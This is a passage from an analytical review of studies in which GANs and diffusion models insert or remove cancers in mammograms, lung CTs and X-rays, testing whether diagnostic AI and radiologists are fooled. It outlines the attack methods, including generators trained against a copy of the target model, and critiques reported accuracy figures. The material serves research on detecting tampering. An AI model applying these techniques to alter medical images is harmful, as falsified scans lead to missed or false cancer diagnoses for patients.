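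They then trained two generators, one to insert cancer and one to remove it. CycleGAN checks that an image converted and then converted back matches the original. They instead penalised each generator directly for changing the image it received, since a lesion takes up only a small part of the breast. The discriminator began as a copy of the trained AI-CAD model with its final layer changed, so the generators were trained against a close variant of the model they were later tested on. An attacker without access to that model might have had less success against it. Zhou and colleagues did not test their edits on any other AI and say that their findings are specific to this one.

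| | Genuine images the AI classified correctly | Edited versions of these that reversed the AI's answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancer images, cancer then removed | 44 of 74 (59.5%) | 42 of 44 (95.5%) |
| Negative images, cancer then inserted | 319 of 364 (87.6%) | 209 of 319 (65.5%) |
| Both | 363 of 438 (82.9%) | 251 of 363 (69.1%) |

Others usually quote the 69.1% figure. It covers only images that the AI classified correctly before the edit, which makes sense for counting the answers that the attack spoiled, but it leaves out the 30 cancer images that the AI missed without any attack. It also mostly reflects insertions, because 319 of the 363 images were negative. Removal, where the potential harm is a missed cancer rather than unnecessary tests, nearly always worked. This may be partly because the model tended not to report cancer. It missed four in ten cancer images before any edit,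 so many of those it detected may have been close to the threshold, where partly erasing the signs of cancer would be enough to change the result.

The AI's AUC was 0.94 on the edited images, with their labels reversed, and 0.82 on genuine images. The model therefore separated fake cancer from fake healthy tissue better than it separated real cancer from real healthy tissue. This would be expected if the generators had learned to exaggerate the features that the model relies on. The reader study did not test whether those features also look like cancer to radiologists.

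### Five readers, five sessions

All five readers specialised in breast imaging. Readers 1 to 4 had 7 to 14 years of experience, and Reader 5 had less than one. They viewed one mammogram at a time, answered "real", "not real" or "unsure", and could not go back to change an answer.

In Session 1 the readers looked at 100 images, which they knew were genuine, to get used to the reduced resolution. In Session 2 they looked at another 100 genuine images, but nobody told them these were genuine. Session 3 was the main test, with 436 images, about half of them altered. In Session 4 the readers trained on 100 examples, each showing a genuine image, its altered version and a third image of the difference between them. No one explained anything or answered questions. Session 5 repeated the main test with 440 new images.

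The table gives the percentage of images that each reader judged correctly. An "unsure" counts as a wrong answer, but the readers used it at most 6% of the time.

| Reader (years in breast imaging) | Session 2: genuine only | Genuine images, before → after training | Altered images, before → after training | All images, before → after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (14) | 89 | 94 → 85 | 29 → 30 | 61 → 58 |
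| 2 (13) | 60 | 65 → 49 | 51 → 65 | 58 → 57 |
| 3 (12) | 92 | 100 → 97 | 35 → 51 | 67 → 75 |
| 4 (7) | 60 | 94 → 95 | 71 → 70 | 82 → 82 |
| 5 (under 1) | 53 | 61 → 65 | 44 → 27 | 53 → 46 |

Session 2 gets less attention than the main test, but it was closer to clinical work in that every image was genuine. The five readers had just looked through 100 images they knew to be real, yet three of them rejected about 40 or more of the 100 images in this session. In 146 of the 500 readings, the reader did not accept the image as genuine.

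Reader 4 accepted only 60% of the genuine images in Session 2 but 94% in Session 3. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the altered images helped by giving readers something to compare the genuine ones with. This seems plausible, but it also means that the accuracy in Session 3 may depend on fakes being common. A radiologist who sees one altered mammogram among many thousands would not have that help, and her false alarm rate might be closer to that of Session 2.

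Before training, the readers recognised between 29% and 71% of the altered images. Experience did not predict how many they recognised. Reader 4, with 7 years, did far better than the three readers with 12 to 14. The altered-image column is misleading by itself because it leaves out how often readers rejected genuine images. Reader 5 recognised 44% of the altered images, more than Reader 1 or Reader 3, but she rejected almost as large a share of the genuine ones, so her overall score of 53% is barely better than guessing. Reader 3 recognised only 35% but accepted practically every genuine image, so when she called a mammogram altered she was nearly always right.

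Most of the altered images had cancer inserted (183 of 221 in Session 3). Before training, individual readers recognized 30% to 71% of these as altered, and 24% to 68% of the 38 images with a cancer removed. The readers' results therefore differed far less between the two kinds of edit than the AI's, which differed greatly. With so few removals, however, chance alone could shift any one reader's figure by about 15 percentage points, and removals are the edits that would matter most to a patient with cancer if missed.

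### What the training changed

Only Reader 3 became more accurate overall. After training, she recognised 51% of the altered images, up from 35%, while her accuracy on genuine ones fell by only 3 percentage points. Reader 2 improved by about as much on the altered images, but she also began to reject half of all genuine mammograms. Reader 1 became more suspicious of genuine images and recognised almost no more of the altered ones. Reader 4's performance stayed the same, and Reader 5 became markedly worse at recognising altered images.

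Zhou and colleagues interpret this more favourably. They write that training helped everyone except Reader 5 to recognise fakes, "at no or little cost" to their judgement of genuine images. Their results support that description only for Reader 3. Even her improvement may be partly due to practice, because she had judged 436 images before the training began and no comparison group repeated the test without training.

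They also argue that hospitals could tolerate some false alarms, because rechecking a suspicious image takes little effort and missing an attack could do serious harm. That depends on how many false alarms there are. A clinic could manage Reader 3's false-alarm rate of 3%, but Reader 2's answers after training would require it to recheck every second mammogram, which would be impractical.

The training may have been too limited. It consisted of 100 examples without commentary, which the readers went through in 19 to 32 minutes.

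| Reader | Seconds per image before training | Minutes spent on training | Seconds per image after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8 | 22 | 11 |
| 2 | 14 | 30 | 18 |
| 3 | 8 | 19 | 9 |
| 4 | 7 | 31 | 6 |
| 5 | 19 | 32 | 17 |

Rushing does not explain the mistakes. These readers spent 6 to 19 seconds on each image, while the median reported for screening is 17 seconds for a whole two-view case. The fastest reader was the most accurate, and the two slowest, Readers 2 and 5, were the least accurate. Looking longer probably did not make them less accurate, since people take longer over decisions they find difficult. But these figures give no reason to expect that telling radiologists to slow down would help them recognise more fakes.

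### In what sense the radiologists were "fooled"

Accounts of the Pittsburgh experiment often overstate what it measured. UPMC (2021), the medical centre where most of the researchers worked, wrote in its press release that the attack had fooled both the AI and human experts, and that the radiologists judged the images' authenticity with an accuracy of 29% to 71%. AuntMinnie's *Tampered medical images can fool both AI and radiologists*, a report in the radiology trade press, repeated the figure. But 29% to 71% is the share of altered images that the radiologists recognised, and their accuracy on all the images in the main test was 53% to 82%. On a test where half the images are altered, an accuracy of 29% would be much worse than guessing, but Reader 1, who recognised 29% of the altered images, was right about 61% of all the images.

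*Adversarially Robust Feature Learning for Breast Cancer Diagnosis* (2024) cites the experiment as having shown that such mammograms can fool both a diagnosis model and experienced radiologists, but "fool" means something different in each case. The model was wrong about cancer, while the radiologists were wrong about whether an image was real. The radiologists made no diagnoses, and Zhou and colleagues list the effect on radiologists' diagnoses as a question for future work.

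The published totals also don't show how often the AI and a radiologist failed on the same image. Shandong Wu, the senior researcher, said in the UPMC release that many of the images had fooled both the model and experienced readers. That may well be true, but the paper reports results for the AI and each reader separately, so the images that misled the AI could be the same ones that the readers took for genuine, or largely different ones.

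### Whether finer images make fakes easier or harder to recognise

The Zurich and Pittsburgh results seem to conflict. In Zurich, the radiologists recognised far more edits in the larger images. In Pittsburgh, Zhou and colleagues made both finer and coarser images, and they conclude that the finer ones were harder to judge.

The Pittsburgh conclusion rests on the two readers who viewed both sets, and on altered images it holds for only one of them. These are the percentages they judged correctly before training:

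| | Altered images, coarse (1024 × 832) | Altered images, fine (1728 × 1408) | Genuine images, coarse | Genuine images, fine | All images, coarse | All images, fine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reader 1 | 61 | 29 | 93 | 94 | 77 | 61 |
| Reader 2 | 31 | 51 | 92 | 65 | 61 | 58 |

Reader 1's recognition of fakes halved on the finer images, while Reader 2's rose. After training, Reader 2 again recognised more fakes among the fine images (65%) than among the coarse ones (47%). But she also called many more genuine images fake at the finer resolution, so she seems to have been more suspicious there rather than more perceptive. Like Reader 1, she had a higher d-prime, which measures the ability to tell fake from genuine images separately from the tendency to call images fake, on the coarse images (about 0.9 against 0.4 before training). The evidence leans towards Zhou and colleagues'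 conclusion, but it is weak because there were only two readers and practice may have helped on whichever set each reader saw later.

Resolution made less difference to the AI than Zhou and colleagues suggest. The edits reversed its answer on 251 of 363 finer images (69.1%) and 240 of 346 coarser ones (69.4%), using the same measure as the headline figure. Zhou and colleagues base their claim that the finer edits were more likely to mislead the model on its AUC for edited images with reversed labels, which was 0.94 at the finer resolution and 0.79 at the coarser.

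The number of pixels cannot determine whether a fake is recognisable. Zurich's larger images had conspicuous grids, yet they had only a quarter as many pixels as Pittsburgh's coarse ones. More pixels allow more detail, and what the radiologist sees depends on whether the generator gets that detail right. Becker and colleagues' generator failed at 512 × 408, while Zhou and colleagues' generator, which had a different design and several times as many training images, did much better with far larger images.

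Neither group tested mammograms at full size. The Pittsburgh originals had 8.5 to 13.6 million pixels, but even the higher-resolution edited images had only 2.4 million. The lost detail probably matters most for microcalcifications. These accounted for 27% of the Pittsburgh cancers, and radiologists judged them less accurately in the blurring experiment described earlier, even when the blur was mild. A full-size fake would contain more fine detail for radiologists to check and for the generator to get wrong. We can't tell from the Zurich grids or the Pittsburgh scores whether radiologists would notice full-size fakes.

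### Edits by newer generators

Both groups used GANs. More recently, researchers have tended to use diffusion models, mostly for harmless purposes, and have seldom tested whether radiologists recognise the edits. *MAM-E*, a diffusion system from 2024, can insert realistic-looking masses anywhere in a healthy mammogram, but no radiologist assessed the results.

Garcia, Mourão and colleagues (2026), in *Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification*, removed lesions from mammograms to create extra healthy examples for training cancer-detection models. They trained a diffusion model only on healthy mammograms, then used it to fill the area around each lesion with new tissue. This left the rest of the image unchanged, whereas a CycleGAN can alter the whole image.

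A radiologist with more than 35 years' experience rated 70 edited and 30 genuine healthy mammograms without knowing which were which. On a five-point scale for whether the image could be a real mammogram, both kinds often scored 2 or 3, and the edited ones scored only slightly lower. The radiologist then rated how healthy the tissue in the marked area looked, and the edited images again scored slightly lower.

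The low scores for genuine images make it harder to conclude that the radiologist was poor at recognizing manipulation. The radiologist complained that the collection itself had low contrast, unrealistic-looking soft tissue and breasts partly cut off at the edge, so a realism score of 2 out of 5 for a genuine mammogram may reflect its quality rather than a suspicion of forgery. The radiologist also did not have to say outright whether an image was fake, so there is no recognition rate to compare with those from Zurich and Pittsburgh.

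Six other radiologists rated 100 of the edited images, with two or three rating each image. They saw no genuine images in this set, so their ratings don't measure how well they could tell edited images from real ones. They found the replacement tissue less convincing when the lesion it replaced was larger. If the same holds for malicious edits, radiologists would find it hardest to recognise the removal of small cancers, which screening is meant to catch early.

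## Lung CT scans with nodules added or removed

A nodule a centimetre across appears on several consecutive slices of a chest CT, so an inserted nodule has to grow and shrink believably from one slice to the next and join up with the vessels and airways around it. That ought to give the radiologist more chances to notice a mistake than an edited mammogram does, since the mammogram has to look right in only one flat picture.

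Mirsky and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University had three radiologists diagnose altered scans without warning them, then told them about the alterations and tested them again. Their study is still the main evidence on how edits to CT scans affect diagnosis. People often misquote it, partly because the paper gives two sets of percentages for the same results.

### Why a generated nodule fits and a pasted one does not

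Mirsky and colleagues' program blanks out part of a scan and fills the gap, leaving a rim of the patient's own tissue around it. During training, the discriminator received the rim together with the filling, so it could learn to reject a nodule that cut across a vessel or floated free where it should have touched the lung wall. To pass the discriminator, the generator had to produce nodules that matched their surroundings.

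Mirsky and colleagues trained the generator for insertions on nodules at least a centimetre across, because larger nodules are more likely to be cancer. They trained the generator for removals only on places with tiny benign nodules. They had also tried CycleGAN, the method used for the Zurich mammograms, but found that it could not insert realistic cancers into three-dimensional scans.

An attacker could instead copy a nodule from another patient's scan, but Mirsky and colleagues expected radiologists to notice this. Lung cancers usually attach to nearby structures such as the lung wall or an airway, and a transplanted nodule has its attachments in the wrong places. CT scanners also leave distinctive local patterns of noise, and the pasted patch has the noise pattern of a different scan. Copying a nodule from elsewhere in the same scan would give the patient two identical nodules, which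 is also suspicious.

In a test on 20 scans, one radiologist caught all 10 pasted nodules but also called 3 of the 10 genuine scans fake. The ten correct detections are unlikely to be luck, because labeling 13 of the 20 scans fake at random would include all ten pasted ones only about 1 time in 650. The three false alarms suggest that someone looking for signs of pasting begins to see them in genuine scans.

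A more recent experiment with a different kind of generator supports the same explanation. In *Auditing Sybil*, Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues (2026) edited CT scans to find out what drives the predictions of Sybil, an AI model that estimates a patient's risk of lung cancer from a single scan. They pasted real nodules into other patients' scans and blended them in with a diffusion model. Two board-certified radiologists compared 110 inserted nodules with their originals, at eleven degrees of blending from none to complete. The radiologists saw artefacts when there was little or no blending, while too much blending turned the nodule into a noticeably different one. Moderate blending preserved the nodule's character and left no visible flaws.

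That experiment had only ten pairs per setting, too few to rule out an occasional visible flaw. The radiologists compared each nodule with its source rather than judging whether it was fake, so their answers do not show how often radiologists recognize a fake. But in both experiments, the problem with pasting was at the join between the nodule and the lung, the part a generative model repairs.

### Diagnosis without a warning

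In a study by Mirsky and colleagues, three radiologists with 2, 5 and 7 years of experience diagnosed 80 scans without knowing that any had been altered. The researchers had added nodules to 30 scans, removed them from another 30 and left 20 unchanged. They also ran the same scans through a screening AI that had won the 2017 Data Science Bowl, a competition in lung cancer diagnosis.

The table counts patients rather than individual nodules. Each radiologist's reading of each scan counts once, so 30 scans give 90 readings.

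| | Radiologists | Screening AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nodules inserted: diagnosed with cancer | 89 of 90 readings (99%) | 30 of 30 scans (100%) |
| Nodules removed: cancer missed | 81 of 90 readings (90%) | 26 of 30 scans (87%) |

The only sign that the radiologists noticed the manipulation was one remark about odd noise. This is unsurprising, since they had no reason to doubt the scans, and it resembles the inattentional blindness in the gorilla experiment. The more important result is that these radiologists, who suspected nothing, misdiagnosed nearly every patient whose scan had been edited. By contrast, the Pittsburgh readers made no diagnoses, and the Zurich readers knew that a computer had altered some of the mammograms.

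Ordinary oversight cannot account for the missed cancers, because radiologists miss lung cancers far less often on genuine scans. In *Beyond Size and Growth* (2025), which compared radiologists with a newer AI model, the radiologists failed to detect 8.2% of malignant nodules, and the ones they missed were small, averaging 7.3 mm across. Mirsky and colleagues modelled their inserted nodules on larger ones, so a radiologist who took them for real would probably report nearly all of them.

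Mirsky and colleagues illustrate two of the ten correct readings, and in neither did the radiologist notice the manipulation. In one, the radiologist overlooked an inserted nodule and so gave the right diagnosis by accident. In the other, the program added too much noise while covering up a removed nodule, which left a hazy patch that looked like a "ground-glass" cancer, a type that appears as a faint cloud instead of a solid lump. The radiologist correctly reported cancer, but only because of the flawed edit.

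The 99% and 90% figures are less precise than they would be with 90 independent readings, because the 90 readings come from three people reading the same 30 scans. Three-quarters of the scans were altered, which would never happen in a clinic. That probably makes little difference to readers who didn't know about it, except that the 60 edited scans gave them many chances to spot a recurring flaw. The only result was a comment about noise.

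### Diagnosis after a warning

Next, the researchers explained the attack to the same radiologists and gave them another 20 scans, half of them altered, to check for nodules that had been added or removed.

The radiologists' accuracy was 61% for insertions and 39% for removals. They raised many false alarms and had little confidence in their answers. They recognised 2 of about 30 removals. The 39% is higher because it is an average of their overall accuracy, which also gives credit for leaving genuine tissue alone.

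The warning improved their diagnoses of patients with inserted nodules. They misdiagnosed these patients in about 9 of 15 readings (60%), compared with 99% before the warning. For patients whose nodules had been removed, they were wrong in about 13 of 15 readings (87%), close to the 90% without a warning. Each group had only five patients, so one changed answer moves these percentages by almost seven points. The improvement on insertions is too large to be explained by one or two answers, but the difference on removals is too small to be meaningful.

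Mirsky and colleagues concluded in a draft of the paper that knowing about the attack could prevent some misdiagnoses from inserted nodules, but that most attacks would probably still go unreported, given the radiologists' errors and low confidence. The second conclusion seems right, because a radiologist who has wrongly flagged several genuine scans and is unsure about the others would hesitate to tell a hospital that someone has tampered with its images.

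### Which percentages are right

In the paper's introduction, the misdiagnosis rates without a warning are 99% for added nodules and 94% for removed ones. With a warning, they are 60% and 87%. Others usually quote these figures, but the rates in the results section are 99.2% and 95.8% without a warning and 70% and 90% with one.

Mirsky and colleagues do not explain the difference. The numbers fit exactly, however, if the introduction counts only the three radiologists and the results section adds the AI as a fourth reader that got every altered scan wrong:

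| | Introduction, as radiologists only | Results section, with the AI added | Counts in the per-patient table |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Insertions, no warning | 99% (89 of 90) | 99.2% (119 of 120) | Radiologists 89 of 90, AI 30 of 30 |
| Removals, no warning | 94% (85 of 90) | 95.8% (115 of 120) | Radiologists 81 of 90, AI 26 of 30 |
| Insertions, after warning | 60% (9 of 15) | 70% (14 of 20) | |
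| Removals, after warning | 87% (13 of 15) | 90% (18 of 20) | |

If this reconstruction is correct, the introduction's figures are better for judging a warning's effect because they exclude the AI model, which cannot respond to a warning. Including the model makes the warning look less useful than it was. For example, it raises the misdiagnosis rate for insertions from 60% to 70%.

The paper's figures conflict with its own per-patient table only for the removals without a warning. According to the table, the radiologists missed the cancer in 81 of 90 readings, not 85, and the AI missed it in 26 of 30, not 30. The combined figure would be 107 of 120, or 89%. The discrepancy barely changes the radiologists' result, but it contradicts the claim that the attack fooled the AI every time, because the AI still reported cancer in four of the patients whose nodules the researchers had removed.

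Solaiyappan and Wen (2021), in *Machine Learning Based Medical Image Deepfake Detection*, confuse misdiagnosing cancer with failing to detect tampering. They give the radiologists' misdiagnosis rate for inserted nodules after a warning as 60% in the introduction and 70% later, and repeat that the AI misdiagnosed 100% of the altered patients. They also compare the 70% with the error rate of their own models, which were trained to distinguish altered from unaltered images of the same kind. The best model reached about 99% accuracy, but on small crops centred on the altered spot, whereas nobody had shown Mirsky and colleagues' radiologists where to look.

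The paper also gives totals of 70 tampered and 30 authentic scans, which combine the 80 scans from before the warning (60 altered) with the 20 from after it (10 altered). An early draft has different numbers because the researchers wrote it while the evaluation was still going on. It reports 50 tampered and 50 authentic scans, and that radiologists missed 96% of the removed cancers.

In the draft's abstract, Mirsky and colleagues claimed that radiologists and AI "could not differentiate between tampered and non-tampered scans". In the abstract published by the USENIX Security conference, they say only that both are "highly susceptible to the attack". The later wording is closer to what they measured, because the radiologists who hadn't been warned weren't looking for tampering and the AI had no way to detect it.

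### Whether three radiologists are enough

Mirsky and colleagues argue that their radiologists agreed with one another so closely that adding more would have been unnecessary. They base this on kappa, a statistic that corrects agreement for luck:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two readers agree on 90 of 100 scans and would have agreed on 50 by chance, kappa is (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.8, which is usually considered high.

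But kappa measures only how consistently these three radiologists responded to these scans, not how typical they are of the profession. If only 40% of radiologists would be misled as consistently as these three were, a random sample of three would still consist entirely of such radiologists about 6% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). Three readers are therefore quite weak evidence that other radiologists would respond the same way, however well the three agree. They also had no more than 7 years of experience, so the experiment included no veterans.

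Radiologists differ considerably even on genuine scans. *LUCQUE* (2026) describes a collection of lung cancer screening scans from Quebec, in which one radiologist marked the nodules on 51 scans twice, at least four months apart. The second time, the radiologist missed an average of 0.12 nodules per scan from the first list. A first-year resident missed 0.57 per scan. The comparison involves a beginner and only one experienced reader, but it shows how much a result can depend on who reads the scans.

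The Pittsburgh specialists also varied widely in how often they recognized altered mammograms. With only their first three readers, Zhou and colleagues would have found a best recognition rate of 51% instead of 71%.

The argument for using only three radiologists is strongest for insertions without a warning. A large nodule that looks real to three radiologists will probably look real to most others. Even if three more radiologists had each been fooled by only half of the insertions, the overall misdiagnosis rate would still have been an alarming 74% or so. The argument is weaker for the results after the warning, which rest on ten altered scans and three people who were mostly unsure of themselves. A single talented reader could have changed those results considerably.

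### Later experiments with edited and generated scans

Reader studies of edited CT scans have been rare since 2019, and the one by Sobieski and colleagues is the closest to a modern repeat of the removal test. They used their diffusion model both to add nodules and to replace nodules with healthy tissue. Two radiologists then sorted 40 small cubes of lung into real and synthetic. Twenty were genuine healthy tissue, and 20 had had a nodule removed.

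The radiologists were right 57% of the time, which the researchers could not distinguish from guessing, and they leaned towards calling the tissue real. If both of them judged all 40 cubes, their true accuracy could be anywhere from roughly 46% to 68%, given sampling error. They may have had a slight ability to tell real tissue from fake, but not enough to be useful in practice.

The radiologists had two advantages in this test that they would not have in a clinic. Each cube was centred on the possibly altered region, with enough genuine tissue around it for comparison, so that they would not have to search. They also knew that some of the tissue was synthetic. Radiologists in a clinic would be unlikely to do better on the same edits.

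*LesionStudio* (2026) concerns emission tomography, a neighbouring field in which a scanner maps a radioactive tracer inside the body. A physician who read images containing both inserted and real lesions found 26 of the 30 inserted ones and 29 real ones. The AUC for telling the two kinds apart was 0.49, no better than chance. The calculation apparently used the physician's confidence in each lesion. If so, the inserted lesions looked as convincing as real ones, much as the fake nodules did to Mirsky and colleagues' radiologists before the warning, but the result does not show how well a reader looking for fakes would have done.

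Other researchers have tested fully generated CT images, usually because they want to share or enlarge medical datasets. These tests measure only whether radiologists can recognise synthetic images when they know to look for them.

The largest is *Realistic High-Resolution Body Computed Tomography Image Synthesis* (2021), in which ten readers each judged 300 CT images of the chest, abdomen and pelvis, half of them made by a GAN. They were right 59.4% of the time. They recognised 51.9% of the synthetic images, which the researchers describe as no different from random guessing. The readers did somewhat better than that, because they called only about 33% of the genuine images fake, and random guessing would have produced the same rate for both.

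The readers' experience made hardly any difference. The three experience groups scored 58.0%, 60.5% and 59.8%. This slightly supports Mirsky and colleagues' argument about agreement, at least for single synthetic images, though group averages can hide a reader as unusual as the best one in Pittsburgh.

Brain scans gave a similar result. In *Overcoming barriers to data sharing with medical image generation* (2021), radiologists distinguished real brain CT images from generated ones with 53.2% accuracy at 256 × 256 pixels, barely above chance, and did no better than chance on smaller images. The low resolution limits this finding, since a normal CT slice has at least 512 × 512 pixels and any flaws in the finer detail would have been lost.

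*Lung-DDPM+* (2025), which presents a newer diffusion model, reports a test in which one radiologist viewed 61 pairs of lung CTs, each with one genuine and one synthetic scan, and had to say which was fake. The radiologist's sensitivity was high, but specificity was much lower. The two would have been equal if the radiologist had to name exactly one fake per pair, because each answer would be right about both scans or wrong about both. The radiologist must therefore have been free to call both scans fake, and often did. The high sensitivity may largely reflect a readiness to call scans fake, and the low specificity does not prove that the synthetic scans looked real.

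Editing methods have since advanced. *M3Dsynth* (2023) is a collection of CT scans in which researchers added and removed lung nodules using diffusion models and two types of GAN, to train software to detect such edits. In *MedForge* (2026), Chen, He and colleagues report that general image editors can now add or erase lesions in medical scans from a written instruction, and they assembled a set of edits covering 19 kinds of disease. Both projects focus on automatic detection. *Toward Medical Deepfake Detection* (2025) also includes human experts, and reports that its detection software outperformed them on generated images from several types of scan.

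Comparable evidence for MRI is hard to find. Mirsky and colleagues show examples of tumours that their method inserted into MRI scans of healthy brains, but their radiologists read only lung CTs. The lung results may not carry over to brain MRI. A healthy lung is mostly air with vessels running through it, whereas the brain has a fairly fixed and symmetrical layout that might make missing or badly fitting structures easier to see.

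### Why removals and insertions differ in difficulty

In Mirsky and colleagues' experiment, insertions misled the radiologists slightly more often than removals before the warning (99% against 90%) but much less often after it (60% against 87%).

If the radiologist has not been warned of tampering, an insertion succeeds if the radiologist reports any of the inserted nodules. A removal succeeds only if the radiologist finds no cancer anywhere in the scan, so every edited spot has to pass for healthy lung. Suppose each attack involves two nodules. If the radiologist spots each inserted nodule 90% of the time, the patient gets a false diagnosis of cancer in 99% of readings. If each removal passes for healthy lung 95% of the time, both will pass in only about 90% of readings. These percentages are illustrative, but they are close to the real results without assuming that removals look any worse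 than insertions.

Radiologists who have been warned about inserted nodules can recheck each nodule in the scan, and there are usually few. A removed nodule leaves nothing to recheck, so they would have to search the whole lung. The lungs hold roughly 5 litres when full, which gives about 600 places to examine if each is a two-centimetre cube. Even if only 1% of the genuine places looked suspicious, there would be around six false alarms per scan. The radiologists' many false alarms and their 2 correct answers out of about 30 are what one would expect from such a search. Radiologists also don't look directly at all of the lung, so they probably didn't examine some of the places where nodules had been removed.

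Searching is only part of the difficulty. Sobieski and colleagues showed their radiologists the suspect tissue directly, and the radiologists still did little better than guess. Healthy lung seems easy to imitate. Nodules rarely take up more than 0.1% of the lung's volume, so a model trained on ordinary scans learns almost entirely from healthy tissue and will normally fill a gap with more of it. A convincing nodule, by contrast, needs a plausible shape, texture and attachment to the surrounding anatomy, all of which a suspicious radiologist can check.

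The gap was much smaller on mammograms, although the Pittsburgh readers judged few removals. They saw the whole image at once and only had to decide whether it was real, so they could react to a flaw anywhere in it without working out where a tumour had been. Zhou and colleagues' generators could also change the entire mammogram, whereas Mirsky and colleagues and Sobieski and colleagues edited only a small part of each scan, which leaves fewer traces for a reader to come across by chance.

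The AI models do not follow the same pattern. In the Pittsburgh study, removals reversed the AI's answer far more often than insertions did, while Mirsky and colleagues' AI was wrong on all 30 insertions but right on 4 of the 30 removals. The inserted nodules were large and distinct, the kind a nodule detector is built to find, and in the removals, leftover noise or a remaining nodule could have triggered the detector. How easily an edit misleads an AI therefore depends on the model and the kind of image, and is weak evidence of how hard the same edit is for a radiologist to recognise.

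## Radiographs and mammograms made or restyled by a generative model

Most researchers who show generated images to radiologists are checking images meant for training diagnostic models, not studying attacks. *Quality Assessment and Model Training Impact of Synthetic Images* (Folguera-Profitós and Piera-Jiménez, 2026) reviewed 160 studies of synthetic medical images and found that only 50 included any evidence from human readers.

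These experiments are useful because some tested recognition with more readers, or newer generators, than the experiments on edited mammograms and lung scans. But in most of them, nobody tries to mislead a diagnostic AI, and the images have no true diagnosis because they don't show real patients. A generator that creates a whole image also has more chances to make a visible mistake than one that changes a small part of a genuine scan, so readers may recognize these images more easily than they would a local edit.

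### Seventeen radiologists and X-rays from ChatGPT

Tordjman, Yuce and colleagues ran the most widely reported of these experiments, described in *The Rise of Deepfake Medical Imaging* (2026). They recruited 17 radiologists, with 0 to 40 years of experience, from 12 centres in six countries. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model available through ChatGPT, to make 77 X-rays of various parts of the body, and mixed these with 77 genuine ones.

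In the first phase, the radiologists didn't know the purpose of the study. They rated the technical quality of each image and gave a diagnosis, and the researchers asked whether they had noticed anything unusual. Half of the images were fake, but only seven of the 17 radiologists said that some were AI-generated.

In the second phase, the radiologists knew that some images were synthetic and sorted the images into genuine and generated. They had apparently seen the same 154 images in the first phase, since the study used 264 in total and 110 of those were in the third phase. The third phase used 55 genuine chest X-rays and 55 from RoentGen, a diffusion model that Stanford researchers built specifically for chest X-rays.

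| Accuracy at telling genuine from generated | GPT-4o set (154 images) | RoentGen set (110 images) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Radiologists, average | 75% | 70% |
| 95% confidence interval for that average | 68% to 81% | 62% to 78% |
| Lowest and highest radiologist | 58% and 92% | Uncertain |
| Lowest and highest of four AI models | 57% and 85% | 52% and 89% |

One table cell is uncertain because a press release appears to report a confidence interval as a range. *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), from RSNA, the society that publishes the journal, gives 62% to 78% as the range of the radiologists' scores on the RoentGen images. The abstract gives the same figures as the confidence interval for the average score. The individual scores probably varied more, as they did on the GPT-4o images.

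The four AI models were multimodal large language models, which are chatbot models that accept images as well as text. *Can Radiologists Identify Fake Radiographs Created with AI?* (Hall, 2026) reports scores on the first set of 85.1% for GPT-4o, 82.5% for GPT-5, 59.1% for Llama 4 Maverick and 56.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two OpenAI models beat the average radiologist but not the best one. GPT-4o fell to 75.5% on the RoentGen images, so some of its success may have come from recognising the style of its own output. The models were judging authenticity rather than disease, and their scores don't measure whether a fake X-ray would mislead an AI-CAD system.

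### What the 41% means

Seven of the 17 radiologists (41%) suspected, without a warning, that generated images were present. News reports have made this figure hard to interpret. The Straits Times' *Fake X-rays created by AI fool radiologists*, a Reuters report, says that 41% "spontaneously identified AI-generated images" and that accuracy then "rose to 75 per cent", as though the 41% were also the share of fakes caught or answers that were correct. The radiologists did not sort images in the first phase, so there is no earlier accuracy to compare with the 75%.

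The 41% is also a rough estimate because it comes from only 17 readers. The share among radiologists in general could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 65%, and would presumably be lower if far fewer than half of the images they read were fake.

Different mixtures of missed fakes and false alarms can produce the 75% accuracy. Tordjman told Hall that the experts missed one in five generated X-rays, which would mean they also rejected about three in ten genuine ones. Missing three in ten fakes and rejecting one in five genuine images would give the same accuracy.

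### Diagnosis, experience and specialty

According to JUCM, an urgent-care journal, the radiologists' diagnostic accuracy was about 92% on both the genuine and the generated X-rays. For a generated X-ray, a correct diagnosis can only mean reporting the finding that the image was supposed to show, so the radiologists generally saw a fracture when GPT-4o had drawn one. If someone had filed that X-ray under a real patient's name, most of them would presumably have diagnosed the patient with a broken bone.

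*Deep generative model of the distal tibial classic metaphyseal lesion in infants* (2024) reports the same pattern in a smaller experiment on X-rays of infants' shinbones. Three radiologists accurately distinguished images with a particular fracture, which matters in suspected child abuse, from images without it, whether the images were synthetic or genuine. When asked which images were synthetic, they were right only 45% to 58% of the time. Their diagnostic skill did not help them recognise the fakes, and it would have led them to the false diagnosis that a forger wanted.

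Years of experience made no measurable difference in Tordjman and colleagues' study, as in the Pittsburgh study. This isn't very surprising, since reading genuine X-rays gives a radiologist little or no feedback on fake ones. But specialists in bones and joints scored significantly higher than the others. Many of the GPT-4o images showed hands, feet or spines, and several of the flaws were in the bones, so the specialists' advantage may disappear on mammograms or lung scans.

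An earlier experiment on knee X-rays weakly supports this explanation. In *DeepFake knee osteoarthritis X-rays from generative adversarial neural networks deceive medical experts* (2022), five orthopaedic surgeons judged the authenticity of 60 images with 65% accuracy, and ten radiologists did so with 59% accuracy. One or two unusually good surgeons could account for the difference.

### Starting from someone's genuine X-ray

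A person who wants to forge evidence of disease can give a generative model a real chest X-ray to work from instead of having it create the whole image. In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much harder these fakes are to recognize.

The study used 320 genuine X-rays showing an enlarged heart, a collapsed lung (pneumothorax), fluid around the lung, or pneumonia. For each one, two general-purpose image models, gpt-image-2 and gemini-3-pro-image-preview, each generated two X-rays with the same finding. One was made from a written description alone, and the other from the description plus a normal X-ray of another person of the same sex and similar age. Four radiologists then viewed the 1,280 generated and 320 genuine images one at a time and called each one real or synthetic.

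| Share of generated X-rays that readers recognised | From text alone | From text and a normal X-ray |
| --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-image-2 | 48.7% | 30.2% |
| gemini-3-pro-image-preview | 63.5% | 37.8% |
| Both models | 56.1% | 34.0% |

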